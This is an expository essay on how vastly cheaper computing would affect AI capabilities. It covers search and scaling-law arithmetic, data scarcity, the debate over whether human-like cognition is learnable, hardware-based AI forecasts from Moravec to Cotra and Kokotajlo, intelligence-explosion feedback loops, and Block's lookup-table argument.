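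The effect of a millionfold fall in price is hard to predict. If each tenfold fall raised use about 32-fold, a smaller response than the one from 2023 to 2025, people would use a billion times as much computing after a millionfold fall and spend 1,000 times as much on it. Annual spending would rise from $196 billion to $196 trillion, more than the world economy produces. The response would therefore have to weaken at some point, but recent growth does not show where.

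A longer record gives some support to the view that demand will keep up. By Kurzweil's estimate, computation per dollar rose a trillionfold over a century, and this did not satisfy demand for computers because people kept finding new uses for them. But they had a hundred years to find those uses, and the economy grew greatly in that time. If molecular manufacturing brought a similar gain within a few years, much of the new capacity might have no immediate use.

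How much cheaper computing could become also depends on the price of electricity. Ho and colleagues compared the H100's price of $30,000 with the roughly $3,000 of electricity it would use in five years at full power. If the chips were free, computing on them would cost an eleventh as much. If they also became 207 times as energy-efficient, the cost would fall about 2,300-fold. A millionfold fall would also require much cheaper electricity or a computer that used far less energy than conventional silicon can.

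## What extra computing buys: search, learning and data

Suppose reversible or molecular machines gave AI developers 10^12 times as much computing for the same money, the figure the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo chose for a thought experiment about AI timelines. The benefit would depend on how quickly the computing required grows as a task gets harder.

### Search

A chess program can choose a move by trying every line of play. A typical position has about 35 possible moves, so looking two half-moves ahead (one by each player) means examining 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions. The work grows exponentially, since each further half-move multiplies it by 35. A machine 10^12 times faster could look about 7.8 half-moves further ahead in the same time, because 35^7.8 is about 10^12. In Go, which has about 250 possible moves per turn, it could look about 5 further.

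The gain is much larger when the work grows only as a power of the problem's size, n.

| How the work grows | What 10^12 times the computing adds |
|---|---|
| n² | problems a million times larger |
| n³ | problems 10,000 times larger |
| 2^n (guessing a key of n bits) | 40 more bits |
| 35^n (chess) | about 8 more half-moves |
| 250^n (Go) | 5 more half-moves |

Making a machine a trillion times faster lets it search keys about 40 bits longer in the same time, which can matter a great deal. A machine that tests 10^12 keys a second needs about 38,000 years to try every 80-bit key, while the faster machine needs about a second. But the faster machine would still need 11 million years for a 128-bit key. Trying every 256-bit key at the Landauer limit, with only one bit erased per key, would take the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years.

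A better method can help more than a faster machine. Suppose a chess program has found a safe move and is considering another. If it finds one reply that would win the program's queen, it can reject the second move without examining the other 34 replies. This method, called alpha–beta search, reduces the positions examined in a search d half-moves deep from about 35^d to about 35^(d/2) if the program tries the best moves first. A program that could look 8 half-moves ahead can then look 16 ahead in about the same time. Brute force would need a machine two trillion times faster to do this.

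In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. It used a neural network to choose which moves to examine. The comparison somewhat understates AlphaZero's computing needs, because its network did far more arithmetic on each position and needed a great deal of training first.

Factoring shows an even bigger difference. The obvious way to factor a number is to try dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. For an 829-bit number, that could take about 10^124 divisions, and a machine a trillion times faster could factor numbers only 80 bits longer in the same time. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number on ordinary computers with a better method, the number field sieve. The work took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core.

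Exponential growth in the worst case is also a poor guide to typical cases. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions. There are 2^n possible choices, and no known method is fast in every case. But if each condition involves only two variables, a simple method is always fast. Engineers routinely use SAT programs to check chip designs with many thousands of variables, which works because real designs have structure that the programs can exploit. Encryption is different because its designers try to make nearly every key hard to find. Most of the tasks people want AI to do probably have structure that programs can exploit, as chip checking does.

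### A scaling law over twelve orders of magnitude

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the computation, parameters and data used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), at OpenAI, found that the error of language models fell smoothly as a power of each. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, then showed that developers had been using too little text for the size of their models, and that the two should grow at about the same rate. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in DeepMind's fit and recalculated it from the same experiments:

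error = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The error is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The 1.82 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of training removes.

The reference model has 10^12 parameters and about 80 trillion training tokens. Its second term is 0.032 and its third is 0.017, so its error is 0.049 above the minimum. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run 10^12 times larger could use a million times as many parameters and a million times as much text. The avoidable error would then fall about 130-fold, to less than 0.0004.

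The total error would fall by less than 3 per cent, and the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token would rise from about 15 to 16 per cent. This small difference compounds over many tokens, so the larger model would assign a typical 1,000-token text a probability about 10^21 times higher than the smaller one. Some of that improvement might come from the rare tokens that require real understanding, such as the last line of a proof.

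These figures may be unreliable because the largest models in DeepMind's experiments had about 16 billion parameters, and the imagined one would have 60 million times as many. The formula also predicts surprise rather than ability, and a small drop in surprise might come with a large gain in ability or none.

### When human text runs out

The imagined run would also need 8 × 10^19 tokens of text. If all 8 billion people alive produced 20,000 tokens a day, they would take about 1,400 years to produce that much.

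In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for text quality and for training on the same text more than once. They expected the stock to run out between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

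The reference run fits that forecast and already uses more than a quarter of the central estimate. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year and the amount of text grows as the square root of the computation, a run would need all 300 trillion tokens in 2027, about 20 months after the reference run. Epoch does not appear to have revised the estimate since 2024, and developers rarely reveal how much text they use.

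With the text capped at 300 trillion tokens, the third term of the formula could not fall below about 0.010, however large the model. A trillion times as much computing would then cut the avoidable error less than fivefold, compared with 130-fold without the cap. Across Epoch's whole range, the reduction would be three- to sevenfold. Data would become the bottleneck long before the extra computing was used up.

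However, developers can get more out of the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines training with fixed text and unlimited computing. Repeating the text too many times makes a model worse, because it memorises particular passages instead of learning general patterns. The researchers corrected this with stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. Combining the predictions of several models also helped, as did training a new model partly on text from an earlier one, if done correctly. The researchers proposed judging each method by the error it would approach with endless computing. Even in their most favourable case, more computing would not reduce the error below a certain level.

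A conference version of Epoch's study, *Will We Run Out of Data?*, also suggests getting around the shortage by training on synthetic data, which AI systems generate, or on data from fields where it is plentiful. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it. AlphaZero could learn chess from games against itself because the rules determine who won. A computer can likewise run code or verify a formal proof, so computing can replace human examples in those fields. Computing cannot supply unrecorded facts, such as the side effects of an untested drug, unless they follow from known facts.

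### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Reinforcement learning uses this kind of checking. A model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Here the returns to computing look different from those of the first stage of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve fitted the results more reliably than a power law:

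R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, C is the computation and R₀ is the starting value of R. A is the ceiling on R, M is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers measured success on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent, its ceiling is 70 per cent, B is 1 and M is 10,000 GPU-hours. It succeeds 50 per cent of the time after 10,000 GPU-hours and 66 per cent after 100,000. A trillion times more computing would not take it above 70 per cent. Developers would need a better method or a better starting model to raise the ceiling.

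Most developers may never reach that ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the curve usually flattens only late in training, beyond what most projects can afford. Before then, about as good a fit comes from a simpler formula, in which each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. That formula must fail eventually, since no model can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. Both formulas predicted results well in mathematics for up to twice the computing used to fit them, but did less well in coding and planning. A trillionfold increase is about 40 doublings, far beyond the range in which either formula has predicted successfully.

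Developers can also use extra computing when the model answers a question, most simply by letting it try many times. Brown and colleagues (2024) gave a model a set of real software repairs, with up to 250 attempts at each, and the share it completed at least once rose from 16 to 56 per cent. Repeated attempts help only if a person or a test can identify a successful one.

The number of attempts a model needs grows exponentially with the number of steps in a task, as it does in search. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row. With a trillion independent attempts and a perfect checker, it would have an even chance of completing 266. A model that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would have the same chance of completing 693 steps on its first attempt.

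Longer reasoning is usually a better use of computing than blind repetition, because the model can notice a mistake and go back. But Gema and colleagues (2025) found that several leading models became less accurate on some tasks, including simple counting questions with distracting details, as they reasoned for longer. More recent models may handle those questions better, but the benefit of extra reasoning time still depends on how well the method uses it.

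### Tasks that wait for experiments

Some work would remain slow even if computation took no time. If a ten-year project includes one year of calculation and nine of trials, unlimited computing would shorten it to nine years. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years.

A more capable AI system could still reduce the delay. It might choose more informative experiments, run several at once or find a quicker substitute, such as the accelerated ageing Microsoft's researchers used to estimate how long glass would keep data. Simulation could also replace some laboratory work. In one of the most accurate practical methods in quantum chemistry, the amount of computation grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a trillion times the computing would let chemists simulate molecules about 50 times larger. That would greatly help anyone designing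 molecular machinery, though they would still have to measure real parts to confirm figures such as the friction in rod logic.

### The claimed proof that human-like AI is out of reach

All these estimates assume that AI systems can learn human abilities from data with a feasible amount of computing. But *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical proof that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the situations involved. If that time doubled with every extra bit needed to describe a situation, a trillion times more computing power would allow for only 40 more bits in the same time, or about five letters of text.

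The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues make her task easier than a real engineer's in several ways:

- She can draw as many examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it.
- The examples contain no errors or bias.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
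- A program that behaves like a person exists, and it fits within her computer's memory.
- Her program needs to choose human-like behaviour only slightly more often than chance, and her method needs to produce such a program only some of the time.

The proof links her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and must decide whether a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable.

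Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Give the method the puzzle's examples as if they were situations and behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

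This would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, which is a contradiction, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human in casual tests but will fail in a vast number of situations. They add that engineers cannot get around this result by building abilities separately and joining them, because that would also be a fast method for the whole task.

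The argument's weak point is that it uses "examples" in two senses. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the informal argument is about examples of human behaviour, whereas the proof needs a method that works on examples from any source that a fast program could imitate. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

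Guerzhoy also showed that the argument would rule out tasks that computers can already learn. The mathematics does not depend on the examples being human, so it would equally prove that computers cannot learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test that neural networks have handled well since 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. Computers can learn these tasks because the data has structure, and image-recognition networks start with a design that suits photographs. He compared the proof's mistake to calling a particular SAT puzzle hard because SAT is hard in general, even though that puzzle might be an easy one with only two variables in each condition.

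Some part of human behaviour may be impossible for any machine to learn. For example, a person with pen and paper can run an encryption program, and nobody could predict the output from examples without the key. Guerzhoy considered repairing the argument this way but found it unpersuasive, since predicting someone's secret code, which another person could not do either, isn't an interesting part of being human-like. He also pointed out that learning might become much easier if the training data included the intermediate steps or the program itself.

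The proof rests on widely believed but unproven assumptions related to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers are easy to check have no fast solution. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) also argued from evolution that if P ≠ NP and no feasible physical process could produce beings with human language, our own existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument is weaker than his main objection. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and it did not work by copying examples of human behaviour, so its success does not show that machine learning is feasible.

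The journal that published the proof has also accepted Guerzhoy's objection for publication. Members of van Rooij's team have repeated their conclusion since 2024 but do not appear to have published a reply to him. His objection is convincing, and as it stands the theorem sets no limit on AI systems trained on human data. The theorem also gives no figure for how much computing a system would need for situations of a given size. Guerzhoy did not prove that human-like cognition can be learned with a feasible amount of computing, and he agreed with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable.

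## AI forecasts that depend on a hardware assumption

Many people have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive, though nobody has shown that it certainly will. Hardware progress is easier to measure than progress in learning methods, so several well-known forecasts start with the price of computing and assume that AI will become more capable as computing gets cheaper.

### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

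The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) based his forecast in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second, which is within Carlsmith's later range.

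Moravec thought humanlike robots would make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000. Computer performance was doubling every year in the late 1990s, and he expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions a second before 2030. He also expected software to keep up. He thought AI had stalled from 1960 to 1990 because researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions a second, and that it recovered once they got faster machines.

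Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly right for arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and cost about $30,000, which works out to about 3 × 10^13 operations a second per $1,000. Newer chips have roughly doubled that, and gaming cards offer somewhat more. This comparison makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because these chips are specialised and Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind.

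His forecast for memory was much less accurate. He put the brain's capacity at 100 terabytes, one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, and expected computers to keep having about one byte of memory for every instruction per second, as they had throughout their history. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, about 1/12,000 of what that ratio implies. Holding 100 terabytes would take 1,250 H100s.

Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. As this picture suggests, AI systems in late 2026 can do advanced mathematics, but no robot has a person's general manual skill. AI systems could converse fluently earlier than the picture implies, since it places social interaction on the peaks.

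### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil used the same method with a higher estimate for the brain, 10^16 calculations a second. According to a list of his forecasts in Computerwoche, $1,000 would buy that much computing power by 2020, computers would simulate an entire brain by 2025, and machine intelligence would match ours by 2030. The "singularity", when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, would come in 2045.

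AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045 as the date of the singularity. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s, and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then perform at least 10^26 calculations a second, about as many as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second, and a year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

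The table compares his dates and Moravec's with the recent trend. The last column assumes that $1,000 bought 7 × 10^13 operations a second at the start of 2026 and that this figure keeps growing by 49 per cent a year.

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Forecast date | Date on the recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | before 2030 | 2027 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2020 | 2038 |
| 10^17 (Kurzweil) | early 2030s | 2044 |
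| 10^26 (Kurzweil) | mid-2040s | 2096 |
| 10^42 (Kurzweil) | 2080 | 2188 |

Kurzweil estimated that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer like Lloyd's could perform 10^42 calculations a second. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter was 10^40, with one bit on each atomic nucleus. Kurzweil assumed about 100 bits per atom, and cited an experiment that had stored 1,024 bits in a molecule with 19 hydrogen atoms. His figure for Drexler's mechanical design was lower, at 10^21 calculations a second in a cubic centimetre, enough for 100,000 brains by his estimate. A litre at the same density would match 100 million brains but give off about 100 megawatts.

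Kurzweil accepted in Edge's *The Singularity* that hardware was not enough, because without the right software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because scanning was improving exponentially. AI Impacts points out that he never compared how fast brain science and hardware were advancing, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready in time. It also questions why the great disruption would come only once machines have a billion times humanity's capacity.

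Nobody has simulated a whole human brain, but developers found another route to the software by training neural networks on text. Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps his forecasts of human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. By then, according to Publishers Weekly's review, he expects people to extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud.

Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI looks more plausible than it did in 2005, even though the hardware is about 18 years behind his schedule. The price of a single brain's worth of computing mattered less than he and Moravec supposed, because a developer can spend billions of dollars training one model and recover the cost from millions of users.

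### Cotra's estimate of the cost of training

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shifted the question from running a human-level AI to training one. Her model is called "biological anchors" because it bases its estimates on the brain and on evolution. As Kokotajlo (2021) explains in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Cotra first estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Her median was roughly 10^35 FLOP, a trillion times the 10^23 that OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model GPT-3.

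She then estimated when developers could afford the equivalent of that run. Her median was a little after 2050, by which time three changes would together supply the trillionfold increase:

- The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, which makes it about 4,000 times cheaper after 30 years.
- Better methods would have a similar effect.
- Developers would spend up to 100,000 times as much on a single run.

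Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for less than a third of the 12 orders of magnitude. The model also limits how cheap hardware can become, which affects the chance of a very late arrival more than the median. When Kokotajlo ran Cotra's spreadsheet with computing prices falling at the full historical pace of Moore's law, the median moved only to about 2045.

Computing prices have so far fallen faster than Cotra assumed, with AI chip performance per dollar doubling about every 1.7 years. In 2022 she brought her median forecast forward to about 2040.

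### A trillion times more computing

Kokotajlo thought Cotra's largest error lay in her estimate of the computing required. To test readers' intuitions, he imagined that a fairy makes all computers a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. He then asked how likely it was that transformative AI would appear by the end of 2020, and sketched five projects that developers might try:

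- OmegaStar is a version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, made ten million times larger, or about the size of a human brain. It trains on 30,000 games and the text of the internet.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10^17 parameters. Developers link many calls to it into programs that divide up large tasks, and select the best of those programs over 50,000 generations.
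- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a virtual world and breeds the creatures for intelligence.
- Skunkworks designs machines by testing about a million variations of each in very detailed simulations.
- Neuromorph builds a simulated brain from a rough scan, runs it for a simulated year and adjusts it, for a total of ten billion simulated years.

Kokotajlo put the chance of transformative AI in this scenario at 90 per cent, and said it would be 99 per cent if he ignored other people's doubts. Cotra's median implied a 50 per cent chance. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who put the chance at 80 per cent but otherwise agreed with Cotra should expect transformative AI around 2040, about ten years earlier than she did.

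A reviewer quoted in *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* thought this would matter only if developers could get a trillion times more computing soon. Kokotajlo replied that he had not assumed they could. He argued that if a trillionfold increase would almost certainly be enough, smaller increases are also more likely to be enough, and those will come sooner.

Another reviewer objected that the examples describe how each project would use its computing but leave readers to assume that the results would be impressive. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for the results. The objection seems fair, especially for Amp(GPT-7). Its planned 10^17 pieces of training data are about 300 times Epoch's estimate of the usable stock of public text, so the project would depend heavily on the video and audio that Kokotajlo also wanted to use.

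The AI researcher Rohin Shah criticized Neuromorph. He calculated that a scaled-down version for the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells, would cost about $3 in computing, and asked why nobody had managed it. Kokotajlo suggested that a worm might be harder to simulate per cell, because its genes can specify each cell individually. Shah replied that even if it were 100 times harder, the project would cost only $300. Kokotajlo still gave Neuromorph better than even odds of success, but thought it the least likely of the five to succeed.

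A reader who worked in aerospace doubted that Skunkworks could do without experiments. For example, engineers lack good data on how rocket fuel sloshes in zero gravity, and a faster computer cannot supply it. Kokotajlo accepted that this might limit the project. He later estimated a chance of perhaps 20 per cent that the scaling trends would level off before computing had grown even a millionfold.

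The thought experiment can't be tested, but Kokotajlo attached a forecast to it in the discussion. He thought transformative AI would probably arrive by 2030 if 100 million times GPT-3's computing would be enough to produce it with 2020's methods. The reference training run used about 5,000 times GPT-3's computing. If that grows fivefold each year from 2025, a run in 2030 would use about 16 million times GPT-3's computing, and better methods would only have to make up the remaining factor of about six. His forecast is therefore still on schedule, but it is still disputed whether that much computing would be enough.

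### Whether hardware or software arrives last

Moravec and Kurzweil assumed that software would soon follow cheap hardware. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out the general argument. Its premise is that computing power beyond that of a human brain will be cheap within several decades. If so, software for human-level AI will probably follow within another two decades, which implies human-level AI before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the software took longer.

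Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) argues that if human-level AI arrives late, the change that follows will probably be faster and less predictable than if it arrives early, because more hardware will already be available to run it. Suppose a human-level program needs 10^15 FLOP/s. If it appears when only the world's largest computer can run it, there will be one copy, and the number will grow only as fast as people build more hardware. If it appears when such a computer can perform 10^21 FLOP/s, its owner can run a million copies at once.

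AI hardware and software have advanced together since 2010. Developers train their best models on some of the largest machines they can afford, and demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so there is no large stock of idle hardware that a new program could use.

A smaller jump is still possible, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. The 100,000 machines imagined earlier for the reference training run could then run about five million copies of the reference model, each producing ten tokens a second. If a model trained this way could do a researcher's job, its developer would have millions of extra researchers almost immediately.

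### Three feedback loops

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for Forethought, describes three feedback loops that could speed up AI development once AI systems can do the work themselves. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chip factories. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability driven by one or more of these loops.

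According to *Three types of intelligence explosion*, AI will probably automate the software loop first, then chip technology, and chip production last. The delays get longer in the same order. Improving the software takes as long as training a new model, which was 58 days in the earlier example. New chip technology takes longer, since TSMC's last two generations were about three years apart. Making more chips requires new factories, which have the longest delay.

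The software loop can speed itself up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI. This assumes that greater efficiency lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. If each doubling of research produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before. If it produces only 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes about 19 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that, based on evidence from past research, both cases are possible but there is a good chance of acceleration.

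The loops also have different limits. Forethought puts the possible gain from software at about 13 orders of magnitude. For chip technology, Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that conventional silicon could reach at most about 70 times the B200's peak efficiency, a gain of nearly two orders of magnitude. Even a machine at the Landauer limit would be about five orders of magnitude more efficient than the B200. Chip production is limited by power. The world generates an average of about 3.3 terawatts of electricity, about 3,000 times what a one-gigawatt data centre uses, so the largest AI system could grow by three or four orders of magnitude before it used all of today's supply.

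Estimates of the speed vary widely. In March 2025 Davidson thought the software loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and might compress as many as ten. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median estimate of about six orders of magnitude of growth in "effective compute" in the first year after AI fully automates the research. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra hardware. Hardware alone, growing fivefold a year, would take almost nine years to provide that much.

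No company had fully automated its AI research by late 2026, so neither estimate had been tested. Both describe gains from software on existing chips, so neither depends on a hardware breakthrough.

### Dettmers and Fu

A hardware assumption can also support a forecast that human-level AI will never come. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the AI researcher Dettmers (2025) argued that hardware limits rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the essay's opening, which OODA Loop reprinted, he complained that the debate often leaves out "the physical reality of computation".

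Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a GPU, replied within days. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers greatly underuse the chips they have, and that designing software and hardware together would bring another tenfold gain. According to Plushcap's summary of the essay, he accepted that hardware has limits but noted that even the best training runs often achieve only about 20 per cent utilisation.

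Memory bandwidth has grown slowly, which gives some support to the idea that GPU progress has stalled. But performance per dollar roughly doubled after mid-2024, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate still allows the 70-fold efficiency gain mentioned above.

Fu is right about utilisation, but the possible gain is modest. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would give a fivefold gain, and the computing used for leading models has grown that much in a single year. His tenfold gain would also need better chips.

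Neither argument settles whether AGI is possible, because that also depends on how much computing AGI requires. To rule out AGI, Dettmers would have to show that it requires more computing than silicon can still provide. Estimates of the requirement differ by many orders of magnitude, and Cotra's median, though high, appears to be within reach.

### Which forecasts need molecular computers

Moravec thought that single-molecule switches might one day fit a billion times as much circuitry into a given space, but that humanlike robots would probably arrive first, without them. AI's progress on silicon supports him so far, although such robots have yet to appear.

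Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 depends on molecular computers, unlike his forecast for 2029. It assumes a $1,000 computer that performs 10^26 calculations a second. At the efficiency of AI hardware in 2026, that computer would draw 100 terawatts, about 30 times the world's electricity supply. Drexler's rod logic would reduce this to 10 gigawatts. Even at the Landauer limit, with 1,000 bits erased per calculation, it would draw about 290 megawatts, which is far too much for a $1,000 computer. Kurzweil was counting on reversible computing to avoid this problem, but nobody has yet built a competitive reversible processor.

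Kokotajlo's hypothetical projects would be just as far beyond what silicon can do if anyone tried to build them. A run of 10^35 FLOP on 2026 hardware would use about 6,500 times as much electricity as the United States generates in a year. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency limit for conventional chips, it would use about 22 years' worth. Rod logic would need about eight months' worth, if Drexler's figures are right.

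Better methods account for part of the 10^35 operations in Cotra's forecast, so no one would have to perform them all. In her median case, the training run would take about 4 × 10^31 FLOP. At the same limit for conventional chips, it would use about 1 per cent of a year's American electricity. That would be very expensive but would not require a new kind of computer.

Molecular hardware would matter most for the speed of a takeoff. If it became cheap before anyone had written a human-level program, a litre of rod logic performing 10^24 instructions per second could run a billion copies of a program that needed 10^15. A molecular factory able to copy itself would also remove much of the delay in chip production, the slowest of Forethought's three loops. Both effects depend on whether molecular hardware arrives before human-level AI. Human-level AI may well come first, because silicon has brought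 AI a long way while molecular manufacturing remains theoretical. AI systems might then help develop molecular computers, which would speed up a takeoff already under way.

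## Philosophical arguments that assume unlimited storage or speed

AIs that match people do not exist only in forecasts. Philosophers have imagined them for decades, often running on computers with far more storage or speed than anyone could build. Better hardware could bear on three different conclusions about such a machine:

- Ability is what the machine can do, such as hold a conversation or prove a theorem.
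- Understanding is whether it grasps what its words mean or merely produces the right ones.
- Consciousness is whether it has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red.

Extra hardware plainly affects what a machine can do, but its effect on understanding and consciousness is much less clear, because a machine might converse perfectly without understanding anything, or understand a great deal without feeling anything.

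### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that intelligent behaviour is not enough to make something intelligent. He was criticising the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. According to that idea, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types is intelligent.

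Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeping those in which one party always replies sensibly. The programmers might model the replies on an imaginary Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for a conversation that begins with the three lines so far, and so on.

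This machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block's machine needs enough storage for its whole table of conversations. Block supposed that there are about 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. Each extra sentence multiplies the total by 10^15, so a trillion times more storage would not be enough to make the conversations one sentence longer.

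The table of conversations would become too large for the observable universe to store well before it covered a full hour. English carries only about one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to guess from those before them. There are therefore about 2^n likely texts of n characters, or 2 × 10^90 texts of 300 characters (about 60 words). In 2002 Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can hold about 10^90 bits, not counting any stored in gravity. Even at one bit per conversation, the table would need more than that, so no nanotechnology could build it.

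Block accepted that his machine might be impossible to build, but he needed it only to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to fit every coherent case, including physically impossible ones. Defining a triangle as a three-sided shape smaller than a galaxy would be wrong even if no larger triangle could exist. Changing the hardware therefore doesn't affect Block's conclusion about the meaning of "intelligence", though it matters a great deal to anyone who cites his lookup table as a reason to doubt that a real machine is intelligent.

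### How long a real table could keep talking

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber agreed that Block's machine is logically possible. He asked what a judge could conclude about a machine that exists.

A judge can try only a sample of conversations, but a random sample is good evidence about the rest. If a machine could reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of succeeding in more than 75 out of 100 random ones would be less than about 1 in 500, and its chance of succeeding in more than 750 out of 1,000 would be less than about 1 in 10^27. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations. To do so from memory, it would have to store at least half of the table.

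Shieber began by assuming that the universe could store at most 10^200 bits, a very generous limit. The table could then cover only about 670 characters, which take less than a minute to say. Even if that limit were too low by 1,000 orders of magnitude, the table would cover less than five minutes of speech.

Block suggested that the table might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replied that dividing matter more finely would not help. According to the holographic principle, an idea from quantum gravity research, the surface area of a region limits how much information the region can hold, whatever it contains.

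A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014), accounts for the time signals take to cross the memory. A larger memory can store longer conversations, but replies from its far side take longer to arrive. With a terabit in every cubic centimetre, a memory one mile in radius could keep up a conversation for 5.6 seconds at normal speaking speed. At one bit per cubic ångström, about the highest density possible in ordinary solid matter, it would store a trillion times more, but the conversation would be only 40 characters longer and last about 8 seconds.

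The same calculation shows that today's language models do not work like Block's machine. The reference model's weights take up 8 × 10^12 bits. At one bit per conversation, a table of that size would cover conversations of only about 43 characters, or eight or nine words. Language models reply sensibly to much longer messages that nobody has typed before, so they cannot be looking up whole conversations. They might still rely on patterns too shallow to count as understanding. Shieber claimed only to have answered Block, and left open whether another argument shows that passing the Turing test is not enough.

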